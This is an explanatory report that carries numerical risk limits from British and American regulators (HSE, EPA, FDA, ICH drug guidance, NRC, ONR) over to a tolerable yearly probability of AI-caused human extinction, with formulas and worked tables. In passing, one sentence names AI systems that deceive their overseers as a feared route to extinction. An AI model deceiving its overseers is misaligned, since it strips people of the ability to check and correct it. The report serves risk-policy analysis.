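# How the Tolerable Annual Probability of AI Extinction Depends on Which Safety Rule It Is Derived From

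## The question and the ways to carry a limit over

Regulators in many countries set numerical limits on the risk that a technology will kill people. These limits cover nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, and substances that cause cancer, and usually take the form of a probability of death, or of a fatal accident, per year or per hour of operation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They wrote that the companies building the most capable AI systems did not appear to have any clear thresholds.

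In September 2026 the general public began debating the risk that AI causes human extinction, meaning the death of every living human. A researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Planes and reactors already have written limits on the risk of death. If the same limits applied to AI, what yearly probability of extinction would they allow? The answer ranges from about 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in $10^{22}$, depending on the limit and how it is carried over to AI.

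All of these answers show what existing safety rules would imply if they were applied consistently to AI, and no regulator has adopted any of them for that purpose. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, notes that no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates it would accept from high-risk AI. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards.

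*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a reason to carry a limit over anyway, arguing that anyone who departs significantly from the norms of other industries must justify it. It argues that regulators should set the tolerance for AI through democratically legitimate processes. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also want public institutions to choose the number, though they regard talk of existential risk as speculative and as one of the means technologists have used to take the choice for themselves. But people's tolerance of risk is not very consistent to begin with. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones."

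### Individual risk, societal risk and tolerability

*Individual risk* is the probability that one specified person dies from a hazard in a year. The person is often hypothetical. In ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a policy document of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the example is someone who lives on the site boundary, or whose way of life brings the highest exposure to radiation. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of the Dutch technical university's online textbook, gives the formula

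$$IR = P_f \times P_{d|f}$$

where $P_f$ is the yearly probability of the accident and $P_{d|f}$ is the probability that the person dies if the accident happens.

*Societal risk* is the frequency of single events that kill many people, set against the number killed. The textbook shows why a regulator might want a second measure with the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 such cars are on the road, they cause 0.01 deaths a year. If 10 million are, they cause 100, and there may well be an outcry, although the risk to any one driver has not moved. (Those hundred deaths come one at a time, so strictly the example is about totals. Societal risk in the narrower sense concerns deaths that come together.)

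Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses both measures. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. Above the *tolerable limit*, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE sets this limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below the *broadly acceptable level*, which is 1 in a million a year for both groups, HSE does not usually ask for further reduction. HSE is moving this framework to new web pages and does not intend to change its principles (HSE 2025).

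Tolerating a risk, as ONR explains the word, means living with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review, and reducing it further when possible, so "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". British law requires a plant's operator to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which comes from evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station.

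Under ALARP, the tolerable limit is a ceiling, not a target. HSE remarks that its upper limits "rarely bite". In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year across the British population, more than a hundred times below the limit for the public. A figure for AI extinction derived from a tolerable limit is therefore the highest probability the rule could allow, and meeting it would not be enough to satisfy ALARP.

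Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not apply these numbers to sabotage or theft. It judges security qualitatively, on the ground that an "intelligent adversary" acts by plan and does not lend itself to numerical estimates. Some of the feared routes to AI extinction look more like sabotage than equipment failure, since they involve terrorists with biological weapons or AI systems that deceive their overseers. One can still ask what probability of extinction would be tolerable, but checking whether AI meets that limit would be much harder than checking a pressure vessel.

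### The F-N line

Engineers draw societal risk as a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill that number or more, and both axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies by ten. An *F-N line* is a limit on such a graph, and the curve for a plant should stay under it. In TU Delft's general form the rule is

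$$F(n) \le \frac{C}{n^{a}}$$

where $F(n)$ is the frequency of accidents with $n$ or more deaths, $C$ is the frequency the rule permits for one or more deaths, and $a$ is the steepness. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-a$.

The slope sets how much rarer a larger accident must be. With a slope of -1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which textbooks call risk-neutral. With a slope of -2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and the rule is risk-averse. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* compares a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing one person with a 1 in a million risk of killing a group of 1,000. Both lead to the same number of deaths in the long run, but people usually find the second less acceptable.

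Regulators and researchers disagree about whether a rule should follow people in this. The Dutch line for chemical plants has a slope of -2, while HSE's inspectors took theirs to have a slope of -1. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn; COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards), HSE cites research that questioned explicit aversion to scale and prefers a plain count of expected deaths. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to F-N lines of any slope, arguing that such criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would rather minimise the average harm from accidents.

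### Four conversions

Let $p$ be the yearly probability of extinction and $N$ the world population, 8 billion.

**Individual reading.** The source limits one person's yearly risk to $r$. Extinction kills everybody, so $P_{d|f}$ is 1 and each person's risk from it is simply $p$:

$$p \le r$$

The conversion does not depend on the size of the population. At $p = r$, each of 8 billion people bears exactly the risk that the rule allows any one of them to bear. In that sense the conversion is faultless, but it does not account for the fact that they would all die at once.

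**Event reading.** The source limits the frequency of its worst event, say the loss of an aircraft, to $f$. Extinction then counts as one more event of the worst class:

$$p \le f$$

The number of deaths again has no effect on the result. This is harder to justify here, because the limit was written for aircraft carrying at most a few hundred people.

**Expected-deaths reading.** NTNU's *Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines the "potential loss of life" as the number of people exposed multiplied by the individual risk. For extinction that is $pN$. If the source tolerates $D$ expected deaths a year, then $pN \le D$, or

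$$p \le \frac{D}{N}$$

This conversion accounts for the number of deaths, but only as an average. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out that a single expected value does not show whether the harm comes from many small events or a few enormous ones. For example, one death a year for 8 billion years and the death of all 8 billion people once in 8 billion years both average one death a year.

**Line extrapolation.** The source has an F-N line. Continue it to 8 billion deaths and read off the frequency:

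$$p \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

Continuing the line requires more of the source rule than the other three methods do. Some F-N rules have a cut-off at a certain number of deaths, so there is no line to continue past that point. HSE directly applies its own criterion for multiple deaths only to major industrial installations, and doubts that it holds even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

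It would be a mistake to pick one of the four and ignore the rest. HSE requires its staff to weigh individual risk and societal concerns together. In the Dutch method for flood defences that TU Delft describes, engineers calculate the failure probability that each criterion allows and may then adopt the strictest. Someone who takes only the individual limit from such a system leaves out the societal part of the rule, which is the stricter part for extinction.

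### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 neighbours and only one possible accident, which would kill all of them. The accident has a probability of $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) a year, and the plant barely meets every limit its regulator has set. The table carries those limits over to extinction, and all its figures were calculated for this report.

| Conversion | What the plant supplies | Arithmetic | Highest yearly $p$ |
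|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reading | $r = 10^{-6} \times 1$ | none | $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) |
| Event reading | $f = 10^{-6}$ | none | $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) |
| Expected-deaths reading | $D = 10^{-6} \times 1{,}000 = 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3} / (8 \times 10^{9})$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 8 trillion) |
| Line, slope -1 | $C = 10^{-6} \times 1{,}000 = 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3} / (8 \times 10^{9})$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 8 trillion) |
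| Line, slope -2 | $C = 10^{-6} \times 1{,}000^{2} = 1$ | $1 / (8 \times 10^{9})^{2}$ | about $1.6 \times 10^{-20}$ (1 in 64 quintillion) |

The expected-deaths reading is almost seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the individual reading, because 8 billion people are 8 million times as many as 1,000. The line with slope -2 squares that ratio, which puts it almost fourteen orders of magnitude below the individual reading.

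Two of the agreements in the table depend on details of the example. The individual and event readings agree only because the accident kills every neighbour. If it killed 100 of them at random, each neighbour's risk would fall to $10^{-7}$ while the frequency of the event stayed at $10^{-6}$. The expected-deaths reading matches the line with slope -1 because the plant has only one possible accident. A plant with many possible accidents, whose risk followed that line from one death up to 1,000, would have about 7.5 times as many expected deaths, and the two results would differ by that factor.

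The value of $C$ in the last row means that the steep line, drawn through this plant's one accident, would allow a fatal accident every year as long as it killed only one person. A steep line is strict for the largest accidents and fairly lenient for small ones, so it is strictest for extinction, the largest accident possible.

### Yearly rates and one-off risks

A limit per year is not a limit on the total. If the yearly probability stays at $p$, the probability that the event happens at some point in $T$ years is

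$$1 - (1 - p)^{T}$$

which is close to $pT$ as long as that product is small. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, kept up for a 70-year lifetime, comes to about 0.7%. In the other direction, a 10% chance within ten years is about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same in each of them (both figures calculated here).

That last condition is doubtful for AI, because the danger may be concentrated in a few moments, such as the first use of a much more capable system. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tallies risk separately over 50 years, over 10 years and per event, because some risks make more sense as the risk of a one-time event than as a yearly rate. Converting a one-off probability $q$ into a yearly probability $p$ requires specifying how often the occasion arises. With $k$ occasions a year, $p$ is roughly $kq$. Timing also affects whether a society complies with a yearly limit. A society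 that runs a risk of 1 in a million every year for 70 years faces the same total risk as one that runs a risk of 7 in 100,000 on a single afternoon. Under a yearly limit of 1 in a million, the society that spreads its risk over 70 years always complies, but the other runs 70 times the permitted risk in the year of that afternoon.

A limit is counted per *exposure unit*, such as a year, and it is easy to swap one unit for another without noticing. HSE's 1 in 10,000 is a risk per person per year, whereas Koessler and colleagues give the same figure for the British nuclear industry per plant-year. Under a per-plant limit, a household within reach of three plants could face three times the risk.

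## Limits on one person's lifetime cancer risk

American regulators measure the risk from a carcinogen as the chance that a person exposed to it over a 70-year lifetime develops cancer because of it. They usually set the limit between one in a million ($10^{-6}$) and one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). HSE's limit for members of the public is also 1 in 10,000, but it applies to each year, so the upper American limit is 70 times stricter.

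### How one in a million became a benchmark

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any that year. Kelly (1991) reports in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* that the panic nearly destroyed the industry, and that the Secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which carcinogens were safe, and in what amounts.

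Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan, replied that the question could not be answered as it stood. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), they argued that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety, so one has to choose a small risk first and then test whether a dose exceeds it. They used a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million, which they called "virtual safety". Kelly reports that Mantel explained the choice by saying "We just pulled it out of a hat." In the paper, Mantel and Bryan acknowledged that the definition was arbitrary and wrote that others could be used as conditions required.

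The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number of this kind because of the Delaney Clause, a 1958 law against carcinogens in food. Farmers could give a carcinogenic drug to livestock only if no residue remained in the meat, and FDA could never prove that none was left. The drug at issue was DES, a hormone that made cattle grow faster. FDA therefore defined "no residue" as a concentration whose cancer risk was too small to matter. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of extracts from the agency's official notices, records that FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million in 1973 and adopted 1 in a million in 1977. In 1979 FDA explained that the old level had been "unduly limiting" without doing much for public health, and that an acceptable level should not significantly increase human cancer risk but should otherwise be as high as possible,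 so that farmers could use the drugs. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA admitted that it was hard to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and chose 1 in a million because it was more cautious.

Rodricks (2019), who took part in the discussions at FDA, credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, then the agency's chief lawyer. A decade later, FDA issued the version of the rule that was still in force in August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

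Any extinction limit derived from this benchmark is therefore only as well founded as FDA's choice between round numbers. The limit would be a hundred times lower if FDA had kept its first figure, and a hundred times higher if FDA had chosen 1 in 10,000.

Kelly, a consulting toxicologist who objected to the cost of cleaning waste sites to this standard, argues that FDA meant one in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which nobody needed to look further, and that other agencies later mistook it for the highest risk anyone should accept. By her analogy, one mile per hour might count as stationary if instruments could not tell whether a car was standing still, but nobody would make it the speed limit on a highway. In British terms, she thinks agencies have turned a broadly acceptable level into a tolerable limit. FDA was partly responsible for the confusion, since its 1979 explanation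 used the words "acceptable risk level". Her distinction still matters for AI because a yearly extinction risk derived from one in a million is closer to the level at which a regulator would stop asking questions than to the level at which it would shut the activity down.

### The EPA's range and the benzene rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has more often used a range than a single number. For Superfund, the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, Kelly found that guidance from 1986 set a target range for lifetime risk of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$. Regulations in 1990 narrowed this to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. They set one in a million as the "point of departure" for discussing a site, and allow the risk to exceed even 1 in 10,000 in some circumstances.

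EPA set its range for air pollution after a lawsuit over vinyl chloride. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had wrongly considered costs before deciding what level of risk was safe. The court required EPA to decide what was safe first and consider costs only in a separate second step, but it left the numbers to the agency. EPA set them in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on benzene from several kinds of industrial plants.

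In the first step, EPA considers only health. It estimates the cancer risk of a person who breathes the highest modelled concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years, and presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. EPA can still accept a higher risk or reject a lower one after weighing the number of people exposed, the number of cases it expects, and the quality of the evidence. In the second step, which must leave an "ample margin of safety", EPA also considers cost and feasibility, and tries to bring as many people as possible down to a risk of 1 in a million.

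EPA had considered simpler rules. One would have judged acceptability only by the risk to the most exposed person, with a limit of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Another would have limited only the total number of cancers, to one case a year. EPA rejected each as a standalone rule because a low risk to the most exposed person may still be unacceptable if many people share it.

EPA's method allows it to accept a risk above the benchmark, as it did for plants that recover by-products from coke ovens. Without the new standards, the most exposed person near one of these plants had an estimated risk of 7 in 1,000. The standards reduced this to 2 in 10,000, still twice the benchmark. EPA didn't require further reductions because it thought the estimate overstated the emissions, and because the next level of control would have cost another $6 million a year without lowering that person's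 risk.

EPA also stated that the two-step test applied under one section of the Clean Air Act and not to its decisions under other laws. EPA was still using the test in 2006, when it reviewed its standards for synthetic organic chemicals, to assess industrial plants for an ample margin of safety. But the agency would not extend the test from air to drinking water, and extending it from benzene to AI is a much larger step that the rule does not support.

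### One in 100,000 for impurities in drugs

Drug regulators chose a limit in the middle of the range. ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a guideline from the international council that harmonises their technical requirements, covers traces of DNA-damaging chemicals left over from manufacture. It allows 1.5 micrograms a day of an unstudied impurity, which corresponds to a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 ($10^{-5}$). The acceptable risk is 1 in a million in the early phases of a drug's development.

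Toxicologists estimate the cancer risk from a dose by starting with the dose that gives tumours to half the animals in an experiment, then drawing a straight line down to a risk close to zero. They use data from the most sensitive species and organ. ICH calls the result "highly hypothetical" and expects the real increase in cancer risk to be much less than 1 in 100,000. It also compares that figure with the ordinary lifetime chance of getting cancer, which is more than 1 in 3.

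### The individual reading

Let $R$ be the lifetime risk that a rule allows. Spread evenly over 70 years, it gives a yearly limit of

$$p \le \frac{R}{70}$$

The results, calculated here, are:

| Benchmark | Lifetime risk | Highest yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's "no residue"; EPA's goal for most people | $10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ (1 in 70 million) |
| ICH's level for marketed drugs | $10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 7 million) |
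| EPA's presumption for the most exposed person | $10^{-4}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 700,000) |

Spreading the lifetime risk limit evenly over the years is a convention. ICH allows a higher daily intake when a treatment is short, so a developer might claim the whole lifetime's allowance for one brief period. That would raise a separate problem about exposure units.

The stricter end of the range, 1 in a million, seems to suit extinction better. EPA tolerates a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for the few people living at a plant's fence line. It estimated that after the coke-oven standards, about 100 people would face a risk above that level and about 70 million would face a risk below 1 in a million. Extinction risk, by contrast, would expose everyone on Earth as much as the people at the fence line. If all 8 billion people bore a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, about 11,400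 of them would develop cancer from it every year (calculated here). It is hard to imagine EPA calling that acceptable, given that it seriously considered a limit of one case a year. Even a risk of 1 in a million would cause about 114 cases a year.

So the lower end, about 1 in 70 million a year, seems the fairer translation, though EPA treats the corresponding lifetime risk of 1 in a million as a goal rather than a hard limit. It left an estimated one million people at higher risk near equipment that leaks benzene, because the next improvement was expensive and might not have worked.

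### The expected-deaths reading

Suppose a plant has 10,000 neighbours, each with a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. Over 70 years one of them, on average, develops cancer because of the plant. That is about 0.014 cases a year, and if every case counts as a death, the limit for extinction is

$$p \le \frac{10{,}000 \times 10^{-4}}{70 \times (8 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 1 in 560 billion a year (calculated here). The individual reading of the same rule gave 1 in 700,000, which is 800,000 times as high.

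Now let the rule cover $n$ people who all bear the full risk $R$, in a world of $N$ people. The expected-deaths reading becomes

$$p \le \frac{nR}{70N} = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{R}{70}$$

This is the individual reading multiplied by $n/N$, the share of humanity that the rule covers, so the two are identical when $n = N$. The factor of 800,000 is 8 billion divided by 10,000 and does not depend on anything about cancer or AI.

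The result is awkward to use because the same limit per person yields a stricter rule for extinction if it comes from a village than if it comes from a city, although the villagers are no better protected. A defender of the expected-deaths reading could answer that the regulator accepted only 0.014 cases a year and never agreed to a larger total. Both descriptions of the plant are accurate. Choosing between them depends on whether the regulator was protecting each person or limiting the total number of cases, and EPA said it was doing both.

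The gap is wider in practice because neighbours don't all bear the same risk. EPA published estimates of how many cancers would remain nationwide after its benzene decisions. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Source of benzene | Highest lifetime risk | Cases a year | Individual reading | Expected-deaths reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.003 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-13}$ |
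| Storage vessels | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.04 | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Coke by-product plants | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.05 | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Equipment leaks | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.2 | $8.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ |

(EPA considered the figures for equipment leaks much too high, and guessed that the true individual risk was nearer 1 in 10,000.)

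For storage vessels, the two readings differ by a factor of about 86,000. A factor of 114 comes from population, because EPA modelled about 70 million people and the world has 114 times as many. The remaining factor of 750 comes from uneven exposure, because the highest lifetime risk was 750 times the average among those 70 million people, which was about 4 in 100 million. The formula above therefore has to use the average risk in the exposed group, while the individual reading uses the highest.

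### What American agencies did in practice

Written benchmarks may be a poor guide to what regulators tolerate in actual decisions. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens in which the agency had a risk estimate before deciding. From official notices and supporting documents, they collected up to three figures for each decision: the lifetime risk of the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the number of cancer deaths expected each year. They then looked for a level above which agencies always acted to reduce the risk, and another below which agencies never did.

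Agencies had one level of individual risk above which they always acted and another below which they never did, and both levels depended on the number of expected deaths. When few deaths were expected, the upper level was about 4 in 1,000 and the lower level was 1 in 10,000. The upper level fell to about 3 in 10,000 as expected deaths approached 250 a year, which would require a population the size of the United States. The lower level fell to 1 in a million for exposures that reached the entire country. One FDA decision did not fit this pattern.

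Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation between the size of the exposed group and the likelihood of regulation, although Sadowitz and Graham (1995) list population size among the factors that the review found to play a part. The finding comes from the 58 decisions with the necessary figures, in which the exposed groups ranged from 9,700 people to 230 million. Regulation depended more on the number of expected deaths. EPA, for example, declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants partly because the total number of deaths was so low, although the most exposed people faced what it called a "relatively high risk".

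Converted to yearly limits on extinction by the individual reading (calculated here), the levels are:

| What agencies did | Expected deaths | Lifetime risk | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acted above | few | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 17,500) |
| Always acted above | near 250 a year | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 233,000) |
| Never acted below | few | $10^{-4}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 700,000) |
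| Never acted below | exposure of the whole country | $10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ (1 in 70 million) |

Agencies acted on risks above the upper level regardless of cost. Between the two levels, they acted if saving a life cost less than about $2 million. Applied to AI, the upper level would mean acting on any extinction risk above 1 in 233,000 a year, whatever the cost.

Kelly cites the same review as evidence that the government's real standard was about 1 in 10,000. That holds for hazards that threaten few people. For a hazard that threatens everybody, the rows for large tolls are the relevant ones, but even those don't cover a risk to the whole world's population. If all 230 million Americans had then borne a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, about three would have died each year, which gives $4.1 \times 10^{-10}$ by the expected-deaths reading. The same risk to 8 billion people would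 cause 114 deaths a year. No American decision could have combined so small an individual risk with so large a toll, so the review cannot show what agencies would have done about it, though the trend suggests that they would have been stricter still.

The sample also has limits. Nearly a third of the death tolls are exaggerated because they were calculated by multiplying the highest individual risk by the whole exposed population, as in the plant with 10,000 neighbours. The evidence on high risks to small groups comes from 19 decisions about workplaces. Almost all the decisions behind the two levels date from the 1980s, mostly under President Reagan. Travis and colleagues note that before then, regulators had generally agreed that a risk of 1 in a million was not worth acting on, however many people were exposed.

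### Does the transfer from cancer to extinction hold?

The benchmarks limit cases of cancer, and some patients survive, so a regulator who accepts one case in a million accepts less than one death in a million. If half the cases were fatal, every limit derived above would fall by half. Adjusting for survival therefore lowers the limits, but by much less than the factor of 100 between the two ends of EPA's range.

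The estimates are also deliberately pessimistic. They assume that a person spends 70 years, day and night, at the point of highest concentration. For saccharin, the official estimate was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, and FDA explained that the true number lay somewhere between zero and 1,200. A regulator who allows an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore expects the real risk to be lower. For AI, it would be fair to compare the limit with an equally pessimistic estimate of the probability of extinction. If only a best guess is available, the limit should be lowered to compensate, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody knows how far the estimates for most carcinogens exceed the real risk.

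Another difference pushes the other way, because each limit applies to only one substance or one kind of source. According to *Framing Environmental Health Decision-Making* (2021), EPA's risk assessments developed around single chemicals, and critics have long wanted them to cover people's combined exposure. Someone exposed to a hundred carcinogens at 1 in a million each bears a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, even though no limit is broken. If AI counts as a single source, the limit stays the same, but if each developer or model counts separately, the total allowed risk grows with their number. Counting them separately would be generous to the industry, especially since humanity can go extinct only once, whereas a person can have many small exposures to carcinogens.

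ICH compares an extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 with the risk of more than 1 in 3 that people already have, and the American nuclear safety goal for cancer rests on a similar comparison. This reasoning does not carry over to extinction, which has no similarly high background risk. Anyone who accepts these limits because cancer is common has no reason to accept the same numbers for extinction and should want lower ones.

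Cancer from a pollutant usually comes after decades of exposure, often late in life, whereas extinction would kill children along with everyone else. The cancers are also largely independent of one another. If 8 billion people each face a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, the yearly toll will usually be close to 114. If the cancers were fully independent, the chance that everyone alive would get one is $10^{-6}$ raised to the power of 8 billion, or 1 in $10^{48{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ (calculated here). An AI that causes extinction with a probability of 1 in 70 million a year has the same expected yearly toll, but the deaths would all come in a single event, and EPA did not write its benchmarks for a hazard like that. Anyone who thinks that losing all of humanity at once is worse than losing the same number of people one at a time will want a limit below 1 in 70 million, but the cancer rules don't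 show how far below.

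## Nuclear safety goals

Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant may add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of death from cancer. Engineers usually convert these limits to annual probabilities of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 2 million) and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 500,000). ONR, the British regulator, has its own targets, including one for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Both regulators set their limits for a machine that can kill many people in a single accident, so these limits are a somewhat closer precedent for extinction risk than the limits for carcinogens.

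### How the NRC chose 0.1%

American reactor regulators worked for two decades without a numerical safety goal. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the agency published in August 2025, explains that nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and worked out the consequences. Some officials proposed numbers anyway. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, suggested to Congress that a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

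After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals. Its 1980 draft limited the total number of deaths as well as the risk to each person. It proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths, and a goal of fewer than 2, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. Both numbers were five times lower for early deaths. The committee treated coal as the alternative, and pollution from a coal plant with the same output would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people.

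The 1986 policy states two goals in words, one for individuals and one for society, and sets no numerical limit on total deaths. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. The NRC uses the two 0.1% objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals. The objective for accidental death applies to the average person within a mile of the site boundary, and the objective for cancer applies to people within ten miles. Both limit individual risk. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that this was true of the cancer objective, whose reference to "the population" had made it look like a limit on harm to society.

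The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought this low enough that people near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". It added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant, and many industry commenters had wanted 1%. So the NRC picked a round number, much as the FDA did with one in a million. The resulting figure for accidental death is half of HSE's broadly acceptable level.

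The numerical limits imply that an American's yearly risk was about 1 in 2,000 for accidental death and 1 in 500 for death from cancer (calculated here), which fits the statistics of the 1980s. Defining a limit as a percentage of other risks is awkward because it would allow reactors to become more dangerous if roads did. In practice, engineers have kept the old figures.

### Core damage and large releases

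To check a plant against the health objectives, an analyst has to model the melting fuel, the escape of radioactive material, the weather and the evacuation. For routine work the NRC therefore uses two simpler targets. *Core damage*, in which the reactor loses its cooling and the fuel is badly damaged, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years ($10^{-4}$). A *large early release*, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years ($10^{-5}$).

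The NRC had originally wanted a stricter goal. Its 1986 policy proposed, for further study, that a "large release" of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large", and one candidate was a release that could kill at least one person off the site. In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

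For new plants, the American industry set a core damage target of $10^{-5}$, ten times stricter than the NRC's. The Commission applauded this but declined to make it a requirement. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended the same $10^{-5}$ for future plants and $10^{-4}$ for existing ones in *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). It asked designers of future plants to achieve the "practical elimination" of accidents that could cause large early releases, rather than giving a frequency for such releases. In nuclear engineering, practical elimination means making such accidents physically impossible or showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. Someone who regards extinction as the AI counterpart of a large early release might prefer that standard to any of the numbers below, but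 would still have to decide what probability counts as extremely unlikely.

### The British targets

ONR publishes its targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, which guide its inspectors. Each target has an upper figure, the basic safety level, and a lower one, the basic safety objective. They correspond roughly to HSE's tolerable limit and broadly acceptable level. For the risk of death to any person off the site from accidents, the figures are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ a year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, whether at once or later through cancer, they are $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ a year. (The physicist Adrian Kent has derived an extinction limit from a different part of British nuclear policy, the rules on radioactive waste.)

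The ALARP duty applies even below the lower figure. The American goals include no equivalent duty. A 1982 draft included the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", but the NRC dropped it in 1983.

### Carrying the limits over

The table applies the conversions to these rules. The extinction figures were calculated for this report, and the 1,000 neighbours are an assumption.

| Rule | Conversion | Arithmetic | Highest yearly probability of extinction |
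|---|---|---|---|
| US core damage target | Event reading | none | $10^{-4}$ (1 in 10,000) |
| US large early release target | Event reading | none | $10^{-5}$ (1 in 100,000) |
| US objective, cancer | Individual reading | $0.001 \times 1/500$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 500,000) |
| US objective, accidental death | Individual reading | $0.001 \times 1/2{,}000$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 2 million) |
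| The same, with 1,000 people inside a mile | Expected-deaths reading | $1{,}000 \times (5 \times 10^{-7}) / (8 \times 10^{9})$ | about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ (1 in 16 trillion) |
| British individual risk | Individual reading | none | $10^{-4}$ limit, $10^{-6}$ objective |
| British target for 100 or more deaths | Event reading | none | $10^{-5}$ limit, $10^{-7}$ objective |
| The same, scaled by deaths | Expected-deaths reading | $100 \times 10^{-5} / (8 \times 10^{9})$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ limit, $1.25 \times 10^{-15}$ objective |

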